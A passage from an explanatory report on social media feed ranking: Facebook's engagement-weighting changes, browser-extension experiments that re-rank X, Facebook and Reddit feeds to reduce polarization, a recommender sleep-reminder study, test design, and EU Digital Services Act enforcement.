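The change helped the business at first. It slowed the decline in comments, and in tests in August 2018 it mostly increased the number of daily users, according to Hagey and Horwitz. Users also found posts from close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. But Metz reports that the measure reduced daily use on Android phones in India, and that by early 2019 the ranking team no longer considered it an effective way to increase visits.

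In the autumn of 2018, Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were doing best. A BuzzFeed list of things that white people are "guilty of saying" had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while its posts on animals and self-care did poorly. BuzzFeed had a reason to complain, having lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of the year, but in November a Facebook researcher found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments. The researcher then checked 13 other publishers and sites and found that the problem extended well beyond BuzzFeed.

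Political parties told Facebook that they had changed what they posted because of the new ranking. One Polish party estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Some parties may have blamed the algorithm for attacks they wanted to make anyway, but Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

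Facebook's data scientists traced part of the problem to long chains of reshares. The formula ranked a post higher if people further down the chain were likely to comment on it or share it again. In early tests, weakening this effect for political and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

The weight on the angry emoji took longer to fix. Merrill and Oremus report that in 2017 every emoji reaction counted as much as five likes. Facebook reduced this to four in 2018. The next year, its data scientists found angry reactions much more often on misinformation and low-quality news, but the company dropped a plan to give different emotions different weights. In 2020, it cut all reactions to 1.5 likes, then cut anger to zero in September. Users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and their activity did not change.

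This success may not show that such changes can usually be made without a tradeoff. People clicked the angry emoji 429 million times a week and the like button 63 billion times. Even at five points each, angry reactions would have added only about 3% as many points as likes, so Facebook gave up very little by ignoring them.

Facebook replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before it existed and that a ranking change was not their source. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said people would exploit any optimisation and that the company had an integrity team to address this. A spokeswoman told Metz that MSI was not a "sea change", because the ranking already used likes, comments and shares, and that Facebook had tested several versions before launch. These are fair answers to the charge that Facebook caused political division or acted without testing, but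 they do not show whether the change improved well-being, its stated purpose.

### The step at which well-being was lost

In *What are you optimizing for?*, Stray and colleagues divide this kind of work into three steps. A company identifies a concept that matters, operationalises it by finding a procedure that detects it, and adjusts the ranking. Facebook's attempt to promote well-being failed at the second step. The company had identified a concept with some evidence behind it, supportive contact with people one knows, and its ranking adjustment was strong enough that publishers and political parties noticed and responded. But it awarded points for interactions and their length, so a quarrel could score as highly as a conversation between friends.

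Better surveys might have revealed this. Jenna Burrell of Data & Society, a research non-profit, told Metz that the document describing the surveys did not mention asking people about the content of posts or comments. A company could show people conversations from their own feeds and ask which ones they were glad to have had. A model trained on the answers could then give a hostile comment fewer points than a kind one, or none.

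Facebook also had an early warning that the measure was failing. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2018 internal survey of 100,000 people, which found no difference in general well-being between users with the new ranking and a group kept off it for six months. If the two groups were about equal in size, the survey could have detected an effect of 0.02 standard deviations. In a separate test, the number of people reporting the highest satisfaction rose by 0.5%. These results don't show that MSI harmed the average user, but they gave the company little reason to assume that raising MSI improved well-being.

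### Removing comments and shares from political posts

After the 2020 election and the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021, Facebook changed how it ranked political posts. In February, Stepanov and Gupta (2021) announced tests for a small percentage of users in *Political Content in Feeds*, and said people did not want politics to take over their feeds. In August, they said some tests would give less weight to how likely a user was to comment on or share a political post, and more to how likely the user was to give negative feedback.

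The change was larger than it sounded, according to an internal document first reported by *The Wall Street Journal*. Techdirt's *Incredibly, Facebook Is Still Figuring Out That Content Moderation At Scale* quotes the document, in which Facebook said it had taken away "all weight" from these predictions. Staff considered this "defensible" because it did not censor viewpoints or rely on imprecise software to demote posts, though Facebook still needed a way to decide which posts were political.

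If posts A, B and C in the example from the start of the section are all political and their comment predictions no longer count, their engagement scores fall to 0.05, 0.10 and 0.06. The order becomes B, C, A, the same order that a survey weight of 3 produced. But a holiday photo with a like rate of 0.05 and a comment rate of 0.01 still scores 0.35, so it moves from below all three political posts to above them. Removing a positive term for one subject improves the order within that subject but also pushes the whole subject down.

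In July 2022, Stepanov and Gupta said the tests had shown that this was an effective way to reduce political content, and that Facebook had applied it worldwide. The Journal's later reporting was less favourable. According to Social Media Today, views of publishers that Facebook considered high quality fell more than views of outlets users trusted less, and complaints about misinformation rose. The Washington Examiner's *Facebook muted political content despite 'high and inefficient' costs* says engagement with outlets such as CNN and Fox News fell by 40% to 60%, and that Zuckerberg ended the programme by the end of June 2022 because of its costs. This is compatible with Stepanov and Gupta's statement only if he ended a stronger version and kept a milder one.

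Facebook had removed a poor proxy for value from political ranking without giving enough weight to a better one. A 2022 Facebook analysis, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, suggests what a better proxy could do. The company predicted whether a user would dislike a post, partly from clicks on the small X that hides it. Using this prediction in ranking raised "worth your time" ratings by 3.3%, raised users' ratings of how well posts helped them understand political issues by 3.9%, and reduced viral inflammatory content by 8–10%. In April 2023, Stepanov and Gupta said Facebook was giving more weight to surveys about what people found informative, meaningful or worth their time.

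### Less politics, then more

*Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) uses public data to estimate the effect on news. It covers 5.2 million posts by 40 American news organisations between 2016 and February 2025, with reactions as a proxy for visibility. Reactions per post fell by about 78% between 2021 and 2024, although the organisations kept posting. Reactions to 21 other pages, including Walmart, Netflix and the NFL, rose over the same period. The two clearest drops, from 1,793 reactions per post to 1,185 in spring 2022 and from 845 to 520 in mid-2023, happened around the time of known changes to the algorithm.

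The 78% fall is measured from a high point. Reactions averaged 2,397 per post in the year around the 2020 election, but 1,551 in the two years before that. From 1,551, the fall to 520 was about two-thirds, which is still very large. The comparison with other pages may also overstate the losses for news, because space in a feed is limited and moving news down moves other posts up. Part of the gap between the two groups may come from gains for Walmart and Netflix.

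Low-quality outlets had received the most reactions around elections, and during the reduction all outlets fell to similar levels. This seems to conflict with the Journal's finding that high-quality publishers lost more, but both could be right because the Journal reported on views in early 2022, while Talaga and colleagues reported on reactions over several years.

In January 2025, Meta reversed its policy on political content. Zuckerberg said the company was "bringing back civic content" (Combs, 2025, *How Meta's content moderation changes will put more politics in your feed*), although his plan to phase out fact-checkers got more attention. Between September 2024 and May 2025, Meta also changed the default on Facebook, so users who once had to change a setting to see more politics now had to change it to see less.

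Talaga and colleagues found that reactions to news then rose from 633 per post to 1,193, but only for low- and medium-quality outlets. The evidence that the new policy caused this is weaker than the evidence about the earlier fall. They estimate that the turning point was 9 December, a month before the announcement, although their range of likely dates extends to 12 January. Donald Trump was also returning to office, and they had only a few weeks of data after the change.

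### What a value costs in use

Companies have a strong business reason to keep engagement in the formula. When Facebook tested a nearly chronological feed in 2018, time spent had fallen by 3% after ten days and was still falling when the test ended. Twitter users given a chronological feed in a long-running experiment saw about 38% fewer posts a day. In *Here’s What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin quote a Facebook employee who wrote that use drops immediately wherever the company disables ranking. The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram also found large drops in use.

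But a company can add a value to the formula without removing engagement, and the effect on user retention then depends on the value. In a separate note, Tom Cunningham, lead author of the workshop paper on ranking signals, distinguishes low-quality content from sensitive content. Low-quality content, such as clickbait and spam, attracts people and then disappoints them, so showing less of it usually helps a platform keep its users. Sensitive content includes nudity, abuse and extreme partisanship. Many users keep coming back for it, so a platform that shows less of it often loses some of them.

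The best evidence about low-quality content comes from a group of Facebook users whose feeds had fewer quality signals than everyone else's. After a month, they were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than other users. Removing signals against clickbait and pages overloaded with adverts had the biggest effect. YouTube saw a similar pattern over a shorter time when it demoted tabloid-style videos. Watch time dipped for some weeks and then recovered.

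For sensitive content, the best evidence is a field experiment by George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and three colleagues, one of whom describes it in ProMarket. In the summer of 2022, 742 users of Facebook, X and YouTube installed a browser extension. For six weeks, a random group of them had posts and comments hidden from view if software predicted that at least two in ten people would find the text toxic. These users spent about 9% less time a day on Facebook and saw and clicked fewer adverts. Across the three platforms, an index of their engagement fell by 0.054 standard deviations. They made up some of the time on other sites such as Reddit, and their own posts became less toxic.

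Cunningham doubted an early version of the toxicity study, partly because users may have dropped out of the two groups at different rates. The study's six weeks were also too short to rule out a recovery like the one YouTube saw. And the platforms' algorithms kept serving toxic posts for the extension to hide, whereas a redesigned feed could replace them with the most engaging civil posts.

Lower engagement doesn't mean that users lost anything they valued. In a second experiment with 4,120 people, the same researchers found that more toxic posts made people 18% more likely to open the comments. Yet for some of these posts, people wanted more money to read similar ones again. Toxicity seems to attract engagement partly by making people curious, and people can be curious about things they would rather not have seen. A company that demotes clickbait can expect to recover its losses if it waits,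 but one that demotes abuse may have to accept a permanent loss, or hope that advertisers like calmer feeds and that regulators and app stores complain less.

### Guardrails

A well-chosen weight can lose its effect on the ranking when someone changes another part of the formula. Suppose the platform in the example settles on a survey weight of 3, which puts B first. A year later, another team wants more conversation and raises the comment weight from 30 to 60. The scores become 3.35 for A, 3.10 for B and 2.76 for C. The order is A, B, C again, and the survey no longer affects it, although the survey weight is still 3.

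To catch this, the guardrail needs to cover the result, such as the average "worth my time" score of the posts people see near the top. A rule against lowering the survey weight would not have prevented it. In the example, the score of the first post falls from 0.60 to 0.30, and an automatic check on every launch would detect the drop.

Limiting individual weights also helps. Merrill and Oremus report that Facebook often gave new features very high weights to encourage people to use them, and that live video could get a weight of up to 600. This helped several low-quality videos spread extremely fast. Facebook capped the weight at 60 only after the Capitol riot.

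Some losses appear too slowly for a launch test to detect, so a company also needs a long-running holdout like Facebook's. With only the first month's figures, Facebook would have had a good argument for removing the quality signals.

Guardrails can also protect engagement from other values. Facebook (2021) told US senators that its staff had goals for safety and objectionable content as well as engagement, and that it would not call an organisation successful if its changes increased both engagement and problematic content. A year earlier, Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, had asked Zuckerberg to extend the reshare change beyond political and health posts. According to her memo, which Hagey and Horwitz quote, he was open to testing it but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook had introduced MSI to serve well-being, but it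 had become a reason to reject a change that might have reduced harm.

### Who has to agree to a loss

An integrity team can propose a change and measure its effects, but the loss in engagement appears in another team's results. The manager responsible for the feed has to accept that loss, and so do the people responsible for advertising revenue if users see fewer adverts. Communications staff will want a decision they can defend in public. According to Metz, when Facebook was choosing between weights of 0 and 0.5 for the angry emoji, the ranking staff asked communications staff which was more "externally defendable".

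In *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* (Hendrix, 2024), Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta for four and a half years, says it is hard to persuade someone to accept worse figures now for a benefit that may take two years to appear. A manager who will be judged in six months has little reason to wait. If a change is likely to reduce visits by 0.5%, the company could lower that manager's target by the same amount, so that supporting the change doesn't look like failure.

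It also helps to agree on the acceptable loss before the test. Otherwise, people can argue that any loss is too large or worthwhile, depending on whether they like the result. For example, the company might decide to accept up to 0.5% fewer visits if reports of harassment fall by at least 5%. Analysts can then say whether the change met that standard, and managers have to defend the standard itself.

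Staff may also avoid naming the value they want to protect. Cunningham writes that in 2020, Facebook told News Feed engineers not to use words such as "trust", "quality" or "authority", and to speak only of what users prefer. This may reduce political criticism, but it makes a change hard to defend if users like the content it demotes. At Meta, all these agreements also depend on Zuckerberg. In 2020 he refused a wider limit on reshares if it would reduce MSI, and in 2025 he brought political content back.

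## Testing a redesigned feed on real users

A company can test a new ranking on its own users, decide against it and publish nothing. Outside researchers can't make a company run such a test, but they can change a feed once it reaches the computers of people who agree to take part.

### Re-ranking a feed in the browser

Researchers can test a redesigned feed on real users with a browser extension, a small program that people add to a browser such as Chrome and that can alter the pages they see, as ad blockers do. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) explains the method and provides code. When someone opens X on a computer, X sends about 35 posts at a time. The extension intercepts them before they appear and sends their text to the researchers' server, which scores the posts and returns them in a new order. The researchers need the participant's permission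 but not X's.

Moving a post down is easier than moving one up, because the extension receives only the posts the platform has chosen. To show other posts, the researchers have to collect them from selected accounts or copy them from other participants' feeds.

Scoring also takes time, and a slow feed could discourage people from using it, whatever its order. The control group's posts therefore have to make the same round trip and take just as long, even though they come back unchanged. In an experiment on X, the extension added about three seconds when the feed first loaded, and only 24 of 1,256 participants mentioned the delay.

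The method can't reach phone apps, whose security features block this kind of interception, so a participant may see a re-ranked feed on a laptop and X's own feed on a phone. The method also can't change what creators post, because a creator with three participants among thousands of followers has no reason to write differently. Like the 2020 Meta experiments, it can't change the feeds of a whole network of friends at once.

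### Hostile political posts on X

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used an extension on X in the summer of 2024 and reported the study in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024). *Science* published the final version as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025). The study's data and analysis code are public.

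A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes: dislike of the other party's supporters, support for undemocratic practices, support for undemocratic candidates, support for partisan violence, opposition to cooperation between the parties, distrust of people in general, unwillingness to mix with opponents, and a biased view of political facts. The researchers treated a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. Such posts made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

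The 1,256 people who finished the study used their ordinary feed for three days and the experimental one for seven. They took part in two parallel experiments, each with its own control group. In one, the extension moved hostile posts down, which cut participants' exposure to them by 91%. In the other, it inserted extra hostile posts that matched the participant's politics, which raised exposure by 23%. The day after the experiments ended, participants rated their feelings towards the other party's supporters from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

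| Change compared with the control group | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, day after | +2.1 (0.2 to 4.1) | −2.5 (−4.8 to −0.2) |
| Warmth, asked within the feed | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Anger, asked within the feed | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, asked within the feed | −3.7 | +4.4 |

The effects on emotion were no longer significant the next day. The effects on warmth were similar for Democrats and Republicans. Nearly three-quarters of participants said they noticed no effect on their experience of X, so few could have guessed which answers the researchers hoped for.

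Northeastern University quotes Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, as saying that the team chose not to remove posts from people's feeds because of concerns about censorship. Instead, the software moved hostile posts down by a number of places equal to the post's position times its hostility score times 10, so a post in fifth place with a score of 4 dropped 200 places. The typical participant viewed 94 posts a day, so for most readers this was close to removal.

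The team found no significant change in visits, time spent, likes or reshares, but this is only weak evidence that a company could make the change without losing engagement. People shown fewer hostile posts reshared 0.46% of the posts they viewed, more than a third below the control group's 0.74%. The experiment was too small to show whether that difference was due to chance.

The researchers also accepted only people whose feeds were at least 5% political, which excluded about a quarter of those they screened. The effect would probably be smaller for an average user, who sees less politics.

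### Five rankings on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of this kind, which began as a competition inviting researchers to submit ranking algorithms that might improve relations between political groups. A panel of academics helped choose three of the submissions, and the organisers added two algorithms of their own, partly funded by Google's Jigsaw unit. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension applied the five algorithms to the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of American adults, while a control group kept the platforms' own order.

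Two of the rankings only reordered posts and comments. "Uprank Bridging" used the average of six ratings by software: reasoning, personal stories, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity. "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" scored each item as:

Score = B − ½P − ½T

B is the same average of six. P is an average for divisive rhetoric, such as fearmongering, stereotyping and moral outrage, and T is an average for toxicity, insults, threats and attacks on people's identity. Suppose a well-argued but furious comment has B = 0.7, P = 0.6 and T = 0.4, and a calmer one has B = 0.6, P = 0.2 and T = 0.1. The furious comment ranks first if only B counts, but the calmer one ranks first under the full formula, with a score of 0.45 against 0.20.

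The other three rankings brought in posts from elsewhere. "Diverse Approval" replaced posts about politics and social issues with ones that a language model predicted both average Republicans and average Democrats would find valuable. This is a form of bridging, but it uses predicted instead of real approval, and the team did not systematically check the predictions. "Challenging Stereotypes" replaced the most political fifth of the feed with surprising posts, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democrat. "Add News" inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets with varied politics. These posts were matched to the user's interests and made up at most 15% of the feed.

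The main measure of polarization combined two things: how much warmer people felt towards their own party's supporters than towards the other's, and how much more comfortable they were having friends from their own party. User experience was measured by whether people said that, on each platform in the past two weeks, they had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, had a negative experience, or seen something bad for the world.

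| Ranking | Polarization (SD) | User experience (SD) | Facebook (min/day) | X (min/day) | Reddit (min/day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
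| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| All five together | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | +0.32* | −0.20* |

An asterisk marks effects that are significant at the 5% level. The table doesn't establish which ranking works best, because each effect has a standard error of about 0.018 SD, giving a 95% interval of about 0.036 SD either way. Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the team's own summary, acknowledges that the rankings' effects can't be distinguished in this experiment. Of the two reordering methods, demoting outrage had a significant effect and promoting constructive posts did not, but the difference between them is well within chance.

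### What the five rankings cost users and platforms

The changes in use were small in minutes but larger as percentages, because participants averaged only about 5.5 minutes a day on Facebook, 3 on X and 1.8 on Reddit in the browser. Recorded time fell by about 7% on Facebook and 11% on Reddit, and rose by about 11% on X. The loss on Facebook is close to the 9% that Beknazar-Yuzbashev and his colleagues found when they hid toxic posts, and it would matter to the company. Over the three platforms, use fell by about 2%, which is statistically significant only at the 10% level.

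The combined usage figures also seem to reflect mainly the two reordering methods. Stray and colleagues report nearly identical changes for those two alone, while a simple average of the changes for all five rankings would be −0.29 minutes on Facebook, +0.13 on X and −0.12 on Reddit. The two reordering methods started about a month before the others, and the statistical model may have given the later ones little weight.

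The increase on X suggests that its ranking wasn't already holding people's attention as well as any ranking could, since outsiders increased time spent there by making the feed more constructive. The team doesn't know why X differed from the other two platforms. The result is a reason to test a change before assuming that it will reduce engagement, but the title's claim of less polarization "without sacrificing engagement" fits X much better than Facebook.

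Users reported a slightly worse experience, mainly because of the Add News and Challenging Stereotypes rankings. Bad news can be depressing, and posts that contradict a reader's expectations can be unpleasant. Both rankings also showed posts from accounts that users did not follow. The team adds that it did not refine the rankings through user testing before the experiment.

Well-being did not change. The estimated effect was −0.003 SD, with a 95% interval of about −0.04 to 0.03, which rules out a benefit as large as the 0.06 SD that people gained from leaving Facebook for six weeks before the 2020 election. Knowledge of the news didn't improve either, even among people with Add News. The researchers tested it with five recent headlines, some of them altered to be false, which is a short test of several months' learning. Empathy with the other party and support for political violence didn't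 detectably change, but trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100.

### How small the effects are

On average, control participants rated their own party about 40 points warmer than the other party on the 100-point scale. The five rankings reduced this gap by 1.5 points. Stray and colleagues compare this with the long-term rise in American polarization, about 0.6 points a year, and conclude that the rankings reversed two and a half years of it. The arithmetic is right, but the remaining gap of about 39 points is still very wide. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who saw a re-ranked feed would be less polarized than the one from the control group about 50.8% of the time.

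The team also describes its 1.5 points as similar to the 2.1 points in the experiment on X, but the two figures measure different things. The 1.5 points are a change in the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other, and part of that change came from people cooling towards their own side. The experiment on X measured only warmth towards the other side.

Small effects need very large samples. For a comparison of two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is approximately:

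n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · (1 − ρ²) / d²

Here d is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (its power). ρ is the correlation between people's answers before and after the experiment. Asking everyone the same questions beforehand helps because much of the difference between people already existed, and analysts can subtract it. The last column below assumes ρ = 0.8.

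| True effect (SD) | People per group, one survey | People per group, with an earlier survey |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1,600 | 560 |
| 0.05 | 6,300 | 2,300 |
| 0.027 | 21,500 | 7,800 |
| 0.02 | 39,200 | 14,100 |

Phone use raises the number of participants needed further, because the extension misses scrolling done on phones. If it reaches only half of someone's scrolling and the effect halves too, the researchers need four times as many people to detect it.

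By this standard, both experiments were small. The Challenge could reliably detect an effect of about 0.034 SD for all its rankings together and 0.05 SD for a single one, but the effect it found was smaller than both. Piccardi and colleagues used a 70-person pilot to plan for a 95% chance of detecting shifts of 2 and 2.5 points, but their published intervals imply a chance of only about one in two. When a test has even odds of detecting a real effect, it tends to succeed when luck has enlarged the estimate, and the estimates that pass are about 40% too large on average. Luck alone is unlikely to explain their results, because warmth moved in the predicted direction in both experiments and on both kinds of survey. But the true shift may well be less than two points.

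The Challenge also tested many outcomes, which makes a false positive more likely. *Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, the public registration by Beknazar-Yuzbashev (2024), lists ten primary outcomes. If none of them had changed and the tests were independent, there would still be a 40% chance that at least one would appear significant at the 5% level. A common but strict correction is to divide that threshold by ten, to 0.5%. The fall in polarization (P of about 0.02) does not meet the stricter threshold, but the decline in user experience (P of about 0.002) does. However, four of the five rankings were designed to reduce polarization, all five estimates show a reduction, and the team registered in advance that it would pool them. The evidence that the rankings reduced polarization is therefore reasonable, though weaker than the evidence that they made the feeds slightly less pleasant.

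### Who was in the sample

| Stage of the Challenge | People |
|---|---|
| Began the screening questions | 255,449 |
| Installed the extension | 17,095 |
| Kept it for a week and completed at least one survey | 9,386 |
| Answered the survey before the November election | 5,700 |
| Answered the survey in January | 3,739 |

Recruitment cost more than $400,000. Nearly half of those who installed the extension are missing from the results, but this does little harm to the comparison. Everyone kept the platform's own ranking for at least two weeks after signing up, so people who left in the first week can't have left because of a new one. Later losses could have biased the comparison if, say, the most partisan users had abandoned the re-ranked feeds, but people with new rankings answered the later surveys at almost the same rate as the control group (a difference of 0.3 percentage points).

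The losses matter more for deciding whom the results describe. The participants did at least 30% of their social media use on a computer and were willing to let strangers' software read their feeds. About 62% were Democrats or leaned Democratic. The final survey also reached far fewer people than the team had hoped. The estimate for polarization combines that survey with the survey taken before the election, when three of the rankings had been running on Facebook for no more than about two weeks. Although the experiment lasted six months, much of the evidence on attitudes therefore comes from shorter exposure.

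The effect may depend on X. When the team excluded everyone who had used X before the experiment, the fall in polarization shrank to 0.015 SD and was no longer significant. When it excluded only those who had used X for more than five minutes a week, the fall was again 0.027 SD. The smaller estimate is too uncertain to show whether the effect depends on X.

### Would a platform-wide change do more?

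Stray and colleagues argue that their results understate what a platform could achieve, for three reasons. A platform could also change its phone app. People who become less polarized share less polarizing material, so their friends would benefit too. And journalists, politicians and other creators would adapt to a ranking that rewarded constructive posts.

The argument about phones is the strongest. If the extension covered half of participants' scrolling, covering all of it might double the effect to about 0.05 SD, though nobody has tested whether the effect grows in proportion to coverage. The argument about friends relies on related experiments, and small changes in each person could plausibly add up.

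Creators' response could be the largest effect and is also the hardest to predict. Polish parties told Facebook that they had made their posts far more negative after its 2018 ranking change, so a better ranking might make posts less negative. But creators would learn to write for the software as well as for readers. Spammers would find weaknesses in the ratings much sooner than 9,386 volunteers did. The team itself found some, and had to drop its rating for nuance because the software mostly responded to the length of a comment.

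One-off methods, such as a conversation with a political opponent, reduce polarization by an average of 5.4 points, but the effect tends to fade. A feed ranking can stay in place indefinitely, so a 1.5-point reduction is more valuable than it looks, as long as the effect lasts. Some of the team are now building GreenEarth, open-source ranking software for Bluesky and related apps. If enough people use it, researchers could begin to see how people who write posts respond to the ranking.

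### A sleep reminder that increased late-night use

Like people, platforms adapt. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a public-spirited campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has over 400 million daily users. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short, friendly videos telling viewers it was late and time to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform added a bonus to these videos' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users. The bonus stopped once a user had been shown one reminder, so it affected at most one of the roughly 400 videos a typical user receives in a day.

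The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. During the campaign, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the group with the bonus, and total use was 2.18% higher. After the campaign ended, total use stayed about 1% higher for six weeks, and late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

Luo and colleagues think the campaign gave the recommender new information about users' tastes. If the platform rarely shows a user celebrity videos, it gets little evidence of whether the user likes them, so it continues to show few of them. In their account, the reminders broke this cycle because some users watched, and the system recorded their interest and then chose videos that suited them better. After the campaign, these users' feeds contained a larger share of games, anime and celebrity entertainment, and a smaller share of current affairs and books. Live broadcasts,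 which are outside the short-video recommender, gained no viewing time.

Random assignment makes the increase convincing, but the explanation is less certain. Games gained much more than celebrity videos, which is odd if the system had mainly learned about celebrities. The effect also seems too large for its cause, since the estimates imply that late-night use nearly doubled among people who saw a reminder because of the campaign. The reminders may have strengthened a habit of staying up, or made people fonder of the platform. The researchers argue against such explanations but can't rule out all of them. The campaign failed to reduce late-night use, but nobody knows whether it left users worse off, because the researchers had no data on sleep or well-being.

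The same thing can happen in a browser experiment. If an extension moves angry posts down, participants click on fewer of them, and X's recommender may then show them fewer. The measured effect then includes both the effect of the researchers' ranking and the effect of the platform's reaction to it.

### Planning a test

Before a platform or university tests a ranking that gives more weight to civil discussion, political scientists and psychologists should choose the main outcome and the exact survey questions, and a statistician should work out how many people the test needs. Registering the plan publicly lets readers judge any later changes. The Challenge team, for example, merged two of its planned outcomes into one and dropped a measure of engagement because of a software fault. The plan should also name the smallest effect worth having, a field the Challenge's registration left blank.

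In the lecture *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, team member Budak (2026) lists the choice of outcomes and the reliance on toxicity scores among the main difficulties. Engineers should therefore check the scores against human labels first, as with any classifier.

A test of attitudes should last at least three months, since industry experience suggests that users take about that long to adjust to a new ranking. A ten-day test can show that hostile posts affect readers, but not that the effect lasts. Engineers should record both the posts that the platform sends and the order in which the extension displays them, so that analysts can separate the effects of each. They should also keep recording for some weeks after the new ranking ends. Checking only whether users had received the reminder would have given a very different picture of the sleep campaign.

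User researchers should first try the ranking on a few dozen people to find out what annoys them. The main test then needs a limit, agreed in advance, on how much worse the experience may get, similar to the limit a company would set on lost visits.

Measuring how a new ranking affects creators requires a different experiment, which only a platform can run. The platform could apply the ranking to everyone in some regions or language communities, leave others unchanged, and compare what people post. Economists know how to design such comparisons, and journalists can judge whether the new posts are better reporting or only more polite. The result would be less precise than one from an experiment on thousands of individuals, because there would be few regions or communities to compare.

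Lawyers and a research ethics board have to settle the terms of consent. Participants should know what the extension reads, and it should stop working when the study ends. But their answers may change if they know exactly what the researchers are testing, so Piccardi and colleagues gave them only essential information about the purpose. Withholding the rest is easier to defend for people who saw fewer hostile posts than for those who saw more and became angrier. The researchers argue that the added posts were already on X and that platforms reorder people's feeds anyway.

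Participants' consent also doesn't cover the people whose posts they see. The Challenge collected 196 million posts and comments that its participants saw, most of them presumably written by people who had never heard of the study, and the team plans to release the data after anonymizing it. An ethics board should decide which such posts researchers may keep before they download any.

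## Meeting European and Australian rules on feed design

For most of social media's history, companies decided whether to look for harm in their feeds. The European Union now requires the largest platforms to check for harm every year and reduce the risks they find. In November 2026, Australia passed a law with similar aims that also gives users a right to turn off personalised recommendations.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

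The EU adopted the Digital Services Act (DSA) in 2022, and it has applied in full since February 2024. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces the act's strictest rules, which cover platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Six of the DSA's articles matter most for feeds.

| Article | What a very large platform must do |
|---|---|
| 27 | Explain in plain language the main criteria that order the feed, and why some count more than others |
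| 34 | Assess systemic risks at least once a year, and before launching features likely to have a critical effect on them |
| 35 | Reduce those risks |
| 37 | Pay for an independent audit at least once a year |
| 38 | Offer at least one version of each recommender system "which is not based on profiling" |
| 40 | Give regulators and approved researchers access to data |

A company can satisfy Article 27 without publishing its ranking weights. For example, it could truthfully list likes, replies and reports as its main criteria without saying whether a reply counts for 2 points or 10. That difference can determine if a user sees an insult or a holiday photo first.

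The duty to assess risk is broader. Isola (2026), in *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA*, notes that the Act does not define "systemic risk" but lists four categories: illegal content, effects on fundamental rights, threats to democratic processes and public security, and a group that covers public health, minors and well-being. The last group includes, in the Act's words, "serious negative consequences to the person's physical and mental well-being". Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures, which may include changes to the recommender system.

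These duties have already changed what one company examines. TikTok's 2023 report listed ten systemic risks and did not mention excessive use. In 2024, after the Commission opened an investigation, TikTok added a category for online well-being and described a default screen-time limit of 60 minutes a day for minors. Meta's reports for Facebook and Instagram still have no separate category for well-being. Meta says that effects on health can arise from every kind of problem, so it counts them when rating each problem's severity. This is a defensible way to classify harms, but as Isola points out, the reports never analyse features that encourage compulsive use.

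The yearly audit is a check on such reports. An auditor can find out whether a company followed its own method and whether its figures are correct. But if nobody has set an acceptable level of risk, the auditor has little basis for calling the remaining risk too high.

Article 40 lets researchers approved by a national regulator request internal data to study systemic risks. They could ask, for example, for a dated record of ranking changes, which would have helped readers interpret the 2020 Facebook experiments. But the article covers data that companies hold and doesn't oblige them to run an experiment. The Act also gives researchers a right to public data, but companies have been slow to honour that right. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the Commission issued preliminary findings on TikTok's handling of such requests in October 2025. That December, it fined X €120 million,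 partly for failing to give researchers access to public data.

The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the Act. It can also fine a company up to 1% for giving misleading answers to the Commission's questions, and impose daily penalties on a company that continues to disobey.

### The cases against TikTok and Meta

In 2026, the Commission issued three preliminary findings about feeds. A preliminary finding sets out the Commission's objections. The company can then inspect the file and reply in writing, and the Commission consults a board of national regulators before it decides.

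| | TikTok, 6 February | Instagram and Facebook, 10 July | TikTok, 6 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features named | Infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications, highly personalised recommendations | The same four | Repeated recommendation of similar videos in the "For You" feed |
| Fault in the risk assessment | Disregarded minors' use at night and how often people open the app | Disregarded minors' use at night and the effects of optimising formats such as reels and stories | Did not adequately assess how the algorithm draws people into "rabbit holes" |
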